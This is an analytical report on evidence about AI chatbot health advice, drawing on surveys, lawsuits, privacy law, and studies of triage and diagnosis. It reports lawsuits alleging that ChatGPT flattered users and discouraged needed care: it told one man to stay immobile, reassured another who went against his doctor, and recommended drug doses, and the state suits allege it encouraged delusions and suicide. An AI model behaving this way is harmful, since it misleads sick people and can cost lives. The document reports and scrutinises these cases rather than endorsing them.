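Some surveys covered all adults, which lowers the results. Verasight's *Americans only somewhat trust AI health advice* reports on an August 2025 survey of 1,000 adults about AI recommendations for lifestyle changes. In an earlier University of Michigan poll, 74% of adults aged 50 and over had little or no trust in AI health information, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Older adults don't trust AI-generated health information*.

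| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Favourable answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raynes and Maese | Recent AI health users | Trust in accuracy | Strongly or somewhat trust | 33% |
| KFF, 2026 | Adults who used AI for physical health in the past year | Trust to provide reliable information | A great deal or a fair amount | 69% |
| KFF, 2026 | Adults who did not | Trust to provide reliable information | A great deal or a fair amount | 18% |
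| Kikuchi and colleagues | Chatbot health users | Helpfulness | Extremely, very or somewhat | 95% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | People who search for health information online | Reliability | Very or somewhat | 63% |
| KFF, 2024 | All adults | Confidence in accuracy | Very or somewhat | 36% |
| Verasight | All adults | Trust in lifestyle advice | Extremely, very or moderately | 46% |

The surveys agree much more closely on how many people choose the most trusting answer. Only 4% of West Health-Gallup's recent users strongly trusted AI, 8% of Annenberg's online searchers called it very reliable, 5% of adults in KFF's 2024 poll were very confident in its accuracy, and 4% of Verasight's respondents trusted it extremely. The large differences are mostly among people with mild opinions, whose answers depend heavily on the options each survey offers.

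West Health-Gallup could test this with its own data. The survey also asked recent users how helpful the information was, with four possible answers and no neutral option, but neither sponsor reported the results in its announcement. Those results would show how many of the people who distrust AI's accuracy still find the information helpful.

### Acting on advice without full trust

Raynes and Maese conclude from the 4% figure that many Americans are making healthcare decisions based on AI "without full confidence in its accuracy". The survey directly measured only one such decision, skipping a visit, which 14% of recent users said they had done.

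At least 10% of recent users skipped a visit without strongly trusting AI, even if everyone who did strongly trust it also skipped one. That is about 4% of adults, or 10 to 11 million people, so Gallup's remark is right if "full confidence" means strong trust.

The 14% who skipped a visit could all be among the 33% who trust AI at least somewhat, so the published results don't show that people are acting on advice they distrust. Gallup could settle this by publishing the trust results for people who skipped visits.

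Full confidence is also a demanding standard. According to Digital Health Insights, Pew found that only 65% of people considered information from health care providers highly accurate, although 85% of adults get health information from providers at least sometimes.

The trust question covered AI health information in general, but a decision usually depends on one answer. Someone might distrust a chatbot on drug doses but accept what it says about a blister. People can also check an answer elsewhere. Among those who had seen AI answers above their search results, 65% told Annenberg they always or often followed links to other sources.

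Acting on uncertain advice can be reasonable when a mistake would do little harm. In simple terms, staying at home costs less than seeing a doctor if:

chance that the advice is wrong × cost of being wrong < cost of the visit

Suppose a visit would cost $150 in fees and lost pay, and wrongly ignoring a rash would cost an average of $1,000 in longer illness and later treatment. Staying home is cheaper on average if the chance of a mistake is below 15%. With chest pain, a mistake could be fatal, so even a 1% chance would be too high. People who can't afford the visit may see uncertain advice as better than none.

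People often ask a chatbot how serious a symptom might be, but they need to know this already to judge how much harm a mistake could do. If the answer wrongly describes the symptom as minor, they will underestimate both the risk and the potential harm.

### Advice that users thought was unsafe

Raynes and Maese report that 11% of recent AI health users said AI had given them information or advice they believed was unsafe. Another 20% were not sure, and 68% said no. West Health-Gallup asked whether an AI tool had "ever" given such advice, so it could have come at any time.

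If recent users are about 40% of adults, the 11% (with a margin of about ±2 points) represents roughly 12 million people, and the "not sure" group represents about 21 million. The second group's uncertainty is understandable, since many people lack the medical knowledge to judge whether advice is safe.

The 11% includes only people who noticed a problem:

share who report unsafe advice = share who received it × share of those people who recognised it

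The share of recent users who received unsafe advice could be higher or lower than the 11% who reported it. If half of the people who received unsafe advice recognised it, the true share would be 22%, and if only a quarter did, it would be 44%. But people can also mistake good advice for unsafe advice, perhaps because it contradicts something a relative told them.

The 11% figure also counts people rather than answers, so it is not an error rate. If each user had asked 10 health questions, and answers that seemed unsafe were spread randomly among users, a rate of about 1 in 86 such answers would have been enough for 11% of users to notice at least one. With 50 questions each, the rate would be about 1 in 430. To measure how often the answers are wrong, researchers have to test them directly.

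The survey also did not ask how dangerous the unsafe advice was or whether people followed it. "Unsafe" could describe anything from an overly hard workout to a lethal dose of a drug. People are less likely to follow advice they recognise as unsafe, so the greatest danger probably comes from unsafe advice that respondents did not recognise and so could not report.

### Cases of alleged harm

Scott Winters, a Florida man and former pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026 over a near-fatal blood clot in his lungs (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). He had asked ChatGPT about recurring dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), the chatbot told him his condition was not yet serious and advised him to stay "recliner-bound" until he had 8 to 10 more episodes. He followed the advice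 and had a massive pulmonary embolism a couple of weeks later, on 13 July 2025.

The advice may have delayed Winters's treatment. He says he had symptoms of an embolism for six weeks that ChatGPT attributed to something else. The advice may also have contributed to the embolism, because sitting still for long periods raises the risk of clots. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports that doctors thought his immobility had probably made the embolism worse. FindLaw reports a stronger allegation, that one doctor said it had caused the embolism.

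OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, quoted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026), said ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care. His statement does not answer the allegation that ChatGPT discouraged Winters from getting care.

In another case, Sam Nelson died of an overdose after combining drugs. Futurism's *Not a Doctor* reports his family's allegation that ChatGPT told him to go to a "dark, quiet room" and never encouraged him to get medical help. In May 2026 the family sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence, defective design and failure to warn, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. They also accuse ChatGPT of practising medicine without a licence by recommending doses.

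The Next Web, citing Futurism, describes the Winters case as the first known attempt to hold the maker of a general-purpose chatbot responsible for harmful medical advice. That description is doubtful because the family in the Nelson suit had made a similar argument two months earlier.

Winters and Nelson both used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. Futurism describes the model as especially sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with users and flatter them. The two men's conversations may therefore be weak evidence of how current models would respond. The chat records should show what ChatGPT wrote, but proving what each man would have done without it will be harder.

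A third lawsuit involves treatment for mental health. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He says he was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he started consulting it.

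### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety. Their allegations include that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions, suicide and violence. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all but Arizona have Republican attorneys general.

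The medical allegation partly repeats earlier private lawsuits. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa accuses OpenAI of failing to give proper warnings or restrict the chatbot's use. Iowa's petition cites a suit by parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son that a fatal drug combination was safe, which appears to be the Nelson case. The state and private suits should therefore not be counted as independent evidence of harm.

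OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep adding safeguards, although no system could be perfect. It also said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. The statement quoted by Newsroom America is mainly about children and does not mention medical advice.

The allegations may also be out of date. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they may all concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states reply that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. The version for teenagers also does not address the advice that adults get.

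Other states have filed similar suits. Florida sued in June, also alleging dangerous medical advice, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). These cases depend largely on what OpenAI told the public about safety, so even a win for the states would not show how often ChatGPT's medical advice is dangerous.

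### Sharing medical records

KFF found that 41% of people who had used AI for health in the past year had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctor's notes. That is 13% of all adults, or about 34 million people. Among adults under 30, the share was 19%.

Most people worry about what happens to this information. In the same poll, 77% of adults said they were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Among those who had uploaded some, 65% were concerned, but only a quarter were very concerned. These figures imply that about 79% of everyone else was concerned:

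(77 − 0.13 × 65) ÷ 0.87 = 79

People who upload records are therefore somewhat less worried than others, but most still have concerns. As with trust, they may decide that an immediate explanation of a test result is worth the risk. The harm from a wrong answer may become clear within days, but people may never learn that someone has misused their data.

Kikuchi and colleagues describe people who use chatbots for health as having mixed feelings about sharing personal health information. In their survey, 29% said they would be extremely or very comfortable sharing it and 42% somewhat comfortable, for a total of 71%, while 26% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. Someone can be both somewhat comfortable and somewhat concerned, so this is consistent with KFF's result.

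West Health-Gallup also asked how comfortable people were sharing symptoms, diagnoses, test results and medications with AI tools (*Comfort sharing physical health issues with AI tools*). West Health says in the subheading of its release that a majority of recent users still prefer a provider for sensitive conversations, but the release includes no figure to support this.

### The health products launched in 2026

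Gallup finished its survey shortly before technology companies began offering chatbots designed to work with medical records. Healthcare Dive reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had introduced chatbots for health questions by late March 2026, and that such tools typically let users connect their records. KFF's *Health Information and Trust* (2026) counted five technology companies that had launched consumer health tools during the year.

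OpenAI announced the first version of ChatGPT Health on 7 January in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). It was a separate space within ChatGPT, open at first to a small group of users. People in the United States could sign in to their providers' portals and import lab results, visit summaries and medical histories through b.well, a company that connects to health records. They could also connect Apple Health and other wellness apps. OpenAI promised not to train its main models on conversations in this space.

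In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reports that more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the separate space. OpenAI therefore let ChatGPT use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission, when it opened the product to US adults on 23 July. ChatGPT asks each time by default, but users can choose to always allow access.

Connected records can show a medication or an earlier test result that a patient forgets to mention. But the records can also be wrong. OpenAI warns that they may still list a drug the patient has stopped taking, and it advises people to check important details against the original source.

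The July version changed which data and conversations OpenAI promises not to use for training. OpenAI says it will not train its main models on connected medical records, Apple Health data or conversations that use them, and will not use them to target advertising. Other conversations follow the user's ordinary ChatGPT settings, which may allow training. In January, a question about a headache had the extra protection if someone asked it in the health space, but since July it has been covered only if ChatGPT uses connected data in the conversation.

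The promise also does not seem to cover someone who uploads a photo of a blood test to an ordinary chat without connecting any records. KFF ran its poll before the July launch, so many of the people who had uploaded medical information had probably done something like this. They may themselves need to turn off training.

Karandeep Singh of UC San Diego Health told the Associated Press that most AI tools have a setting for this. KFF says some companies have promised not to train on conversations with their health tools, but those promises may not cover general chatbots.

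OpenAI says it removes imported data from its systems within 30 days after a user disconnects an account, but details that ChatGPT has already included in a conversation remain until the user deletes that conversation.

### Where HIPAA applies

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It applies to health care providers, insurers and companies that handle patient data on their behalf. Whether it protects a piece of medical information depends on who holds it, not on how sensitive it is.

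HIPAA protects a blood test result stored by a hospital, but generally not a copy that the patient sends to a chatbot company. OpenAI confirms in *What is ChatGPT Health?* that HIPAA does not apply to consumer health products of this kind. It also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, which hospitals can use in compliance with HIPAA, so the same test result can have different legal protection depending on whether the patient or the hospital gives it to OpenAI.

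The United States has no general privacy law to fill this gap, Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). Each company sets its own rules for how it collects, uses, shares and stores health data. A company that broke its promises could still face a lawsuit under consumer protection laws like those the states are using against OpenAI. But it can also change its future terms, and users would have to notice the change.

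## How good the advice is when tested

AI models often diagnose written cases as well as doctors. People who use the same models to assess a medical problem do much worse than the models do alone, and in a randomised trial at Oxford they did no better than people who used a search engine or other familiar sources. The West Health-Gallup survey doesn't measure how good the advice was, because it recorded only whether users believed AI had ever told them something unsafe.

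Researchers test the advice in three main ways. They give a model a written case and compare its answer with one doctors agreed on, which shows how well it does when someone has already picked out the relevant facts. They ask members of the public to consult a chatbot about a made-up problem, which also tests whether people mention the right symptoms and understand the reply. Or they study patients with real symptoms, which comes closest to what the survey's respondents did, but the right answer is harder to establish.

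### Written cases

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which models matched or outperformed clinicians on selected written cases. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases in a simulation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) cites an experiment in which a model working alone solved diagnostic problems better than physicians, even when the physicians could use a model.

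Cases like these are often unusual and come with a detailed history, while someone asking about a sore throat may type one sentence. Models seem to do worse when they have little information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a study of 29 cases from a medical reference work, in which several well-known models drew conclusions too soon and were wrong 80% of the time. That figure probably applies to the early stage of a case, when a doctor would still be listing possible causes, so it does not contradict the Microsoft result.

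Someone deciding whether to see a doctor needs triage, a judgement of how urgently they need care and from whom, more than a diagnosis. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of NHS 111, the British health service's advice line. Both chatbots sent all five emergency cases to the emergency department. The NHS checker missed one, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness, and recommended a call with a nurse instead. Both chatbots overrated the urgency of a kidney infection.

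Five emergencies are too few to show that a chatbot is safe. A chatbot that missed 20% of emergencies would still have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting all five right.

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with much newer models, reported in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. In July 2026 they put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1. A third of the questions described emergencies. Respiratory physicians rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

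| Result | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable answer | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Urgency rated too low, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Urgency rated too low, emergencies only | 8.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Consistent answer when asked again | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The models made more mistakes on the highest-stakes questions. ChatGPT-5.5 underrated 4 of the 50 emergencies, though with so few questions the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 19%. When the researchers repeated questions several days later, ChatGPT-5.5 gave a clinically different answer to about one in 17 (last row). This matters to patients because someone who asks only once sees only one of those answers.

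Xiao and colleagues deliberately included many more emergencies than patients would ask about, so the error rates for all 150 questions do not describe everyday use. The questions also covered only respiratory medicine, and a model that does well on asthma may do worse on abdominal pain.

A study in BMJ Open tested five chatbots in February 2025 with questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts found problems in 49.6% of the 250 answers, according to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*. About 30% of the answers were "somewhat" problematic, and roughly 20% had more serious problems. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that the researchers worded the questions to push the models towards misinformation. This is a useful way to find weaknesses, but it makes the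 49.6% a poor estimate of how often an ordinary question gets a bad answer.

Nearly a quarter of recent AI health users asked about mental health, mostly with general chatbots. Mental health advice is harder to test with written questions, because a good clinician has to draw information out of the patient. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with 8 experts and 14 trainees in simulated psychiatric interviews. On objective measures of clinical skill, the best medical model scored an average of 27 percentage points below the trainees and 37 below the experts. But raters scored the best models higher than the experts for expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22) and for the suitability of the treatment they proposed (3.48 against 2.96). A patient can easily notice warmth but may not notice that the chatbot failed to ask an important question.

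### How a health benchmark works

AI companies often report results on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring method. In OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians write a list of criteria for each test conversation. They give each criterion positive points if a good answer should meet it, or negative points if it describes a mistake. An AI model then checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is:

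score = points earned ÷ total of all positive points

Suppose someone writes that their father has collapsed and does not respond. In this made-up example, an answer could earn 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance, 6 for explaining how to check his breathing and 4 for using plain language. It could lose 8 points for suggesting that they wait. An answer that explains the breathing check in plain language but never mentions an ambulance earns 10 of the 20 possible points, or 50%. If it also suggests waiting, it earns 2 points, or 10%.

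This method gives credit for partly good answers, which suits health questions better than marking against a single right answer. But the overall score is an average over thousands of conversations, so a model can score well and still give a few dangerous answers. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) notes that HealthBench includes emergency triage and that OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside it. The researchers still found that ChatGPT Health made serious triage mistakes in their test.

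### Physicians' ratings of everyday answers

In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, Penn State researchers Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) report on a week-long competition they ran at the university in autumn 2024. Students and staff wrote their own health questions, real or imagined, and put them to ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3. They submitted 212 answers. Nine physicians rated these from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for potential harm, with one physician rating each answer.

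The physicians rated 76.2% of the answers 3 or higher for accuracy, which the researchers counted as accurate. The physicians rated 67.3% of the answers 2 or lower for potential harm, which the researchers counted as not harmful. The remaining third had at least "average" potential for harm.

That third probably overstates the risk to patients. Some participants posed as doctors seeking help with a case, and the answers they received had a median harm rating of 3, compared with 1 for answers to people writing as patients. The competition also offered $1,000 for the entry with the highest harm ratings, which gave participants a reason to look for dangerous answers. Other prizes rewarded accurate answers, so the contest could have distorted the results in both directions.

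The models have also improved since then. Even within this group, ChatGPT-4o did better than the rest, with 84.6% of its answers rated accurate and 80.8% not harmful. But it supplied only 26 answers, so the accuracy rate has a margin of error of about ±14 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied two-thirds of all the answers and lowered the average.

The researchers presented the study at a conference in June 2026, which made its results look newer than they were. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* says the error rate was roughly double that of human physicians. The study does not directly support that comparison, because no physicians answered the same questions.

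Questions of 60 to 250 characters got the most accurate answers, with a median rating of 4, compared with 2 for the shortest questions. A short question may leave out the detail that separates a harmless problem from a dangerous one. Giving the models access to medical textbooks and guidelines did not reliably improve their answers. Medical professionals preferred Gemini's original answer to the one it wrote with these sources in 136 of 140 cases.

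### Triage by ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy and colleagues, most of them at Mount Sinai in New York, tested ChatGPT Health soon after OpenAI launched it in January 2026. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results. They collected 960 answers by testing each of the 60 cases in 16 variants, which changed details such as the patient's race and sex or whether a friend had played down the symptoms.

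ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency in each answer. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to decide which level was right. The table shows the results for the half of the cases that had a single correct level.

| Correct advice | Cases | Answers | Answers that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
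| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of emergency cases in 33 of 64 answers, the source of the widely reported 52% figure. But the four emergency cases came from only two scenarios. It underrated a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes, in 5 of 32.

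ChatGPT Health's explanations show what went wrong. In the asthma case, it recognised that a raised carbon dioxide level was an early sign of breathing failure, but treated the sign as less important because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the diabetes case, it made mistakes only when the case included lab results. It sometimes described the condition as mild because some values were still normal, although the condition is an emergency even at an early stage.

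Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four emergencies that are easier to recognise (stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery). ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Including these answers in the main test would have cut the share of emergencies rated too low from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). The percentage depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers choose, so the study is better evidence that ChatGPT Health can miss a worsening condition than of how often it misses emergencies in general.

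In all 33 answers that underrated the urgency, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours rather than stay at home. That delay could be fatal in a severe asthma attack. For patients who could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health recommended an unnecessary doctor's appointment in 65% of answers, but it never sent any of them to the emergency department.

When two neighbouring levels were both reasonable, adding a reassuring comment from friends or family raised the share of answers that moved to another level from 3% to 13%. Nearly all of those answers stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable. Mentioning obstacles such as a lack of insurance or transport made no significant difference.

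ChatGPT Health was also inconsistent in showing a banner with a crisis line link to people who described suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the case included only symptoms, and in none when it also included normal lab results. In further tests, the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 cases, and less reliably when the patient had a specific method in mind.

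OpenAI disputed how well the test reflected real use. According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations with follow-up questions and had so far given access to a limited number of users. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment."

The point about follow-up questions is partly fair, because a chatbot that can ask whether an inhaler is helping may recognise the severity of an asthma attack it would otherwise underestimate. But Ramaswamy and colleagues had already supplied the important facts, including that the patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. The disclaimer is a weaker defence, since people will ask about urgent symptoms whatever the product is meant for.

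Requiring the model to answer with a single letter may also have affected the result. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports a test of six leading models on the same 60 cases in four formats. The models were slightly less accurate when they read the cases in a patient's own words and could answer freely. They did better when they read the patient's own words but still had to choose a category. The format therefore changes the measured error rate, but this test is little evidence that the forced choice alone made ChatGPT Health look unsafe.

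### The Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues tested whether access to a chatbot helps people judge a medical problem. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. They posted a first version in 2025 and published the study in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

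The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it replies. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website, often the NHS's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, and each group supplied 600 responses. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions they had considered.

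| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | About 47% (inferred) | No significant difference from chatbot users |

Bean and colleagues report that the control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than chatbot users, meaning the control group's odds were 1.76 times theirs. If a third of chatbot users named one (odds of 0.5), about 47% of the control group did (odds of 0.88). Using a chatbot therefore made people worse at identifying what might be wrong. It also did not make them better at deciding what to do.

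Across all four groups, people chose the right level of care 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the problem was, which can lead someone to skip a visit they need.

The gap between 95% and 34% may partly reflect the scoring. The researchers did not penalize wrong guesses and counted an answer as correct if it included one relevant condition, so a model that listed many conditions had an advantage over a person who named one or two. This would not explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, because the researchers scored both groups the same way.

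### Where the conversations failed

In one of the trial's scenarios, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema with friends. The likely danger is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, or bleeding around the brain, which needs emergency treatment.

In the researchers' example, the participant first tells the chatbot that their head really hurts and asks what to do. The chatbot suggests meningitis. The participant then chooses urgent primary care, explaining that the symptoms could mean meningitis. The answer gets credit for naming a relevant condition, because meningitis is on the doctors' list. But the participant would still go to the wrong place, because urgent primary care is for people who do not need specialised hospital treatment.

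Two real participants who used GPT-4o for this scenario got opposite advice. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. A sudden headache is an important warning sign of bleeding around the brain. Someone without medical training may not know this, but a doctor would probably have asked how the headache started.

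When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because people left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Participants added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

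Fewer than 34.5% of people named a relevant condition in their final answer, about half the share who had seen one in their conversation with the chatbot. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of those suggestions were right. Of the conditions people named in their own answers, 39% were right, barely better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

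Some mistakes came from the models alone. One recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number. Others gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. Participants also limited the answers they got by asking narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress. Some participants steered a chatbot away from a mistake.

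Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with AI models playing patients. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57% of the time, well above the human result, and their scores only weakly predicted how people did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot will help someone who is ill.

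Participants did not seem to notice that the chatbots had not helped them. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend such models to friends or family for medical purposes. This is another reason not to judge the quality of AI advice by how helpful its users find it.

The trial has two important limitations. Participants read about an invented illness and earned £2.25, while a person in pain knows how it feels and has a strong reason to get the answer right. The models are also more than two years old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but GPT-4o already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given all the facts, so more knowledge could add little. Better questions and clearer advice could help much more.

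### Chatbots that ask more questions

Breda and colleagues, all at Google, tested that idea on people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their symptoms to an AI system built on the company's Gemini model. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions. One let users lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four sought more information, such as when the symptoms had started and how severe they were, before reaching a final list of possible diagnoses.

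The versions that drew out more information were 27.6% more accurate on average. Questions from a standard medical interview worked about as well as questions the AI chose itself. The gain in accuracy fits the Oxford finding that people leave out important symptoms, and suggests that better design can fix part of the problem without a more knowledgeable model.

The AI also did better than clinicians who read the same conversations. The researchers checked 517 cases against the diagnosis participants said a provider had given them. The AI had about 2.6 times the clinicians' odds of including the right diagnosis among its five suggestions. When clinicians were confident in their own list, they did about as well as the AI, so its advantage came from the cases where they were less confident.

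This is strong evidence that AI can make good use of what patients write, but the comparison was harder for the doctors than an appointment would be because they could not examine anyone or ask their own questions. The participants' reports of their diagnoses could also be wrong, and some already had a diagnosis when they used the AI, which may have influenced how they described their symptoms.

The accuracy figures also leave out people who never saw a provider, because they had no diagnosis to compare with the AI's suggestions. This excludes those who stayed at home after reading the suggestions, who matter most for the question of skipped visits. The researchers measured whether the AI named the right condition, but not whether it gave the right advice on how quickly to get help.

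Trials in ordinary care have not settled whether chatbots give correct advice either. In the Sichuan hospital trial, Chen and colleagues measured how a chatbot changed prescriptions, tests and return visits, not whether its advice was right. A better trial would offer people a chatbot before they decide whether to make an appointment, then follow their health for several months, including those who stay at home.

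### AI search summaries

More than half of recent AI health users had read AI search summaries, but tests of chatbots may not reliably show how good those summaries are. People often type only a few words into a search box, so a summary usually appears before they have described their age, medical history or other symptoms. The low ratings for very short questions in the Penn State competition suggest that this missing detail could make the summaries worse, although that study tested only chatbots.

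The nearest comparison in the Oxford trial is Command R+, which also searches the web before it answers. Its users did no better than those of the other models, so web search was not enough to fix the problems in the conversation.

The control group's better result may not apply to people who rely on search summaries either. Search engines used AI summaries much less in autumn 2024, and many people in that group ended up on the NHS website. Someone who searches today may read only the summary. Researchers could test this by randomly showing people results with or without a summary and asking them to choose a level of care.

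### Deciding whether to skip a visit

AI reassurance is not a good reason to stay at home with symptoms that could be an emergency, such as chest pain, trouble breathing or a sudden severe headache. Even the best model in the 2026 test by Xiao and colleagues underrated the urgency of about one in 12 respiratory emergencies. ChatGPT Health recognised the classic emergencies in its test but often missed a worsening asthma attack. People should therefore be especially careful when a familiar condition stops responding to its usual treatment.

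The risk is lower when symptoms are mild and the person can easily change their mind, but how they ask still matters. The Oxford and Google results suggest saying when a symptom started and how it has changed, asking an open question, and telling the chatbot to ask for any information it needs before answering. It also makes sense to ask which signs would mean that staying at home is no longer safe.

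The value of AI advice also depends on what people would use instead. Robert Wachter, a doctor at UC San Francisco, says in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the advice is "substantially better than nothing". The Oxford trial does not fully support him, because participants without a chatbot, who could use a search engine, did at least as well as those with one. His argument is stronger for current models. It is also stronger for people who cannot afford a doctor than for those who skip a visit they could have made.

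### Why the error rates cannot be multiplied by 14 million

The 52% of emergencies that ChatGPT Health underrated can't be applied to the estimated 14 million adults who skipped a visit because of AI, since most people who skip a visit do not have an emergency. Multiplying the two figures would give more than 7 million people with a missed emergency in a single month, which is absurd. In that test, ChatGPT Health also told every patient whose emergency it underrated to see a doctor within two days.

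The useful number is the share of people who needed care among those whom AI had reassured. It depends on how common serious problems are among those who ask, as well as on how often AI misses them:

share who needed care = (s × m) ÷ (s × m + (1 − s) × r)

Here s is the share of people with a serious problem, m is the share of those people whom AI wrongly reassures, and r is the share of everyone else whom it correctly reassures. No study has measured these numbers for the people in the survey. The table uses invented values, with r set at 60%, to show how much the answer depends on them.

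| Serious problems (s) | Wrongly reassured (m) | Needed care, among those reassured | Out of 14 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.08% | 12,000 |
| 1% | 20% | 0.34% | 47,000 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.44% | 61,000 |
| 5% | 20% | 1.72% | 241,000 |

The highest result is about 20 times the lowest, although none of the assumptions is extreme. The formula also treats everyone who was reassured as equally likely to skip a visit. People with worse symptoms may go to a doctor whatever the chatbot tells them, which would lower the results. People who leave out an important symptom may be more likely both to get false reassurance and to stay at home, which would raise the results.

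In the Oxford trial, people without a chatbot also underestimated how serious their problem was, and they chose the right level of care about as often as chatbot users did. Even an accurate count of missed illnesses would therefore not show how many were missed because of AI.
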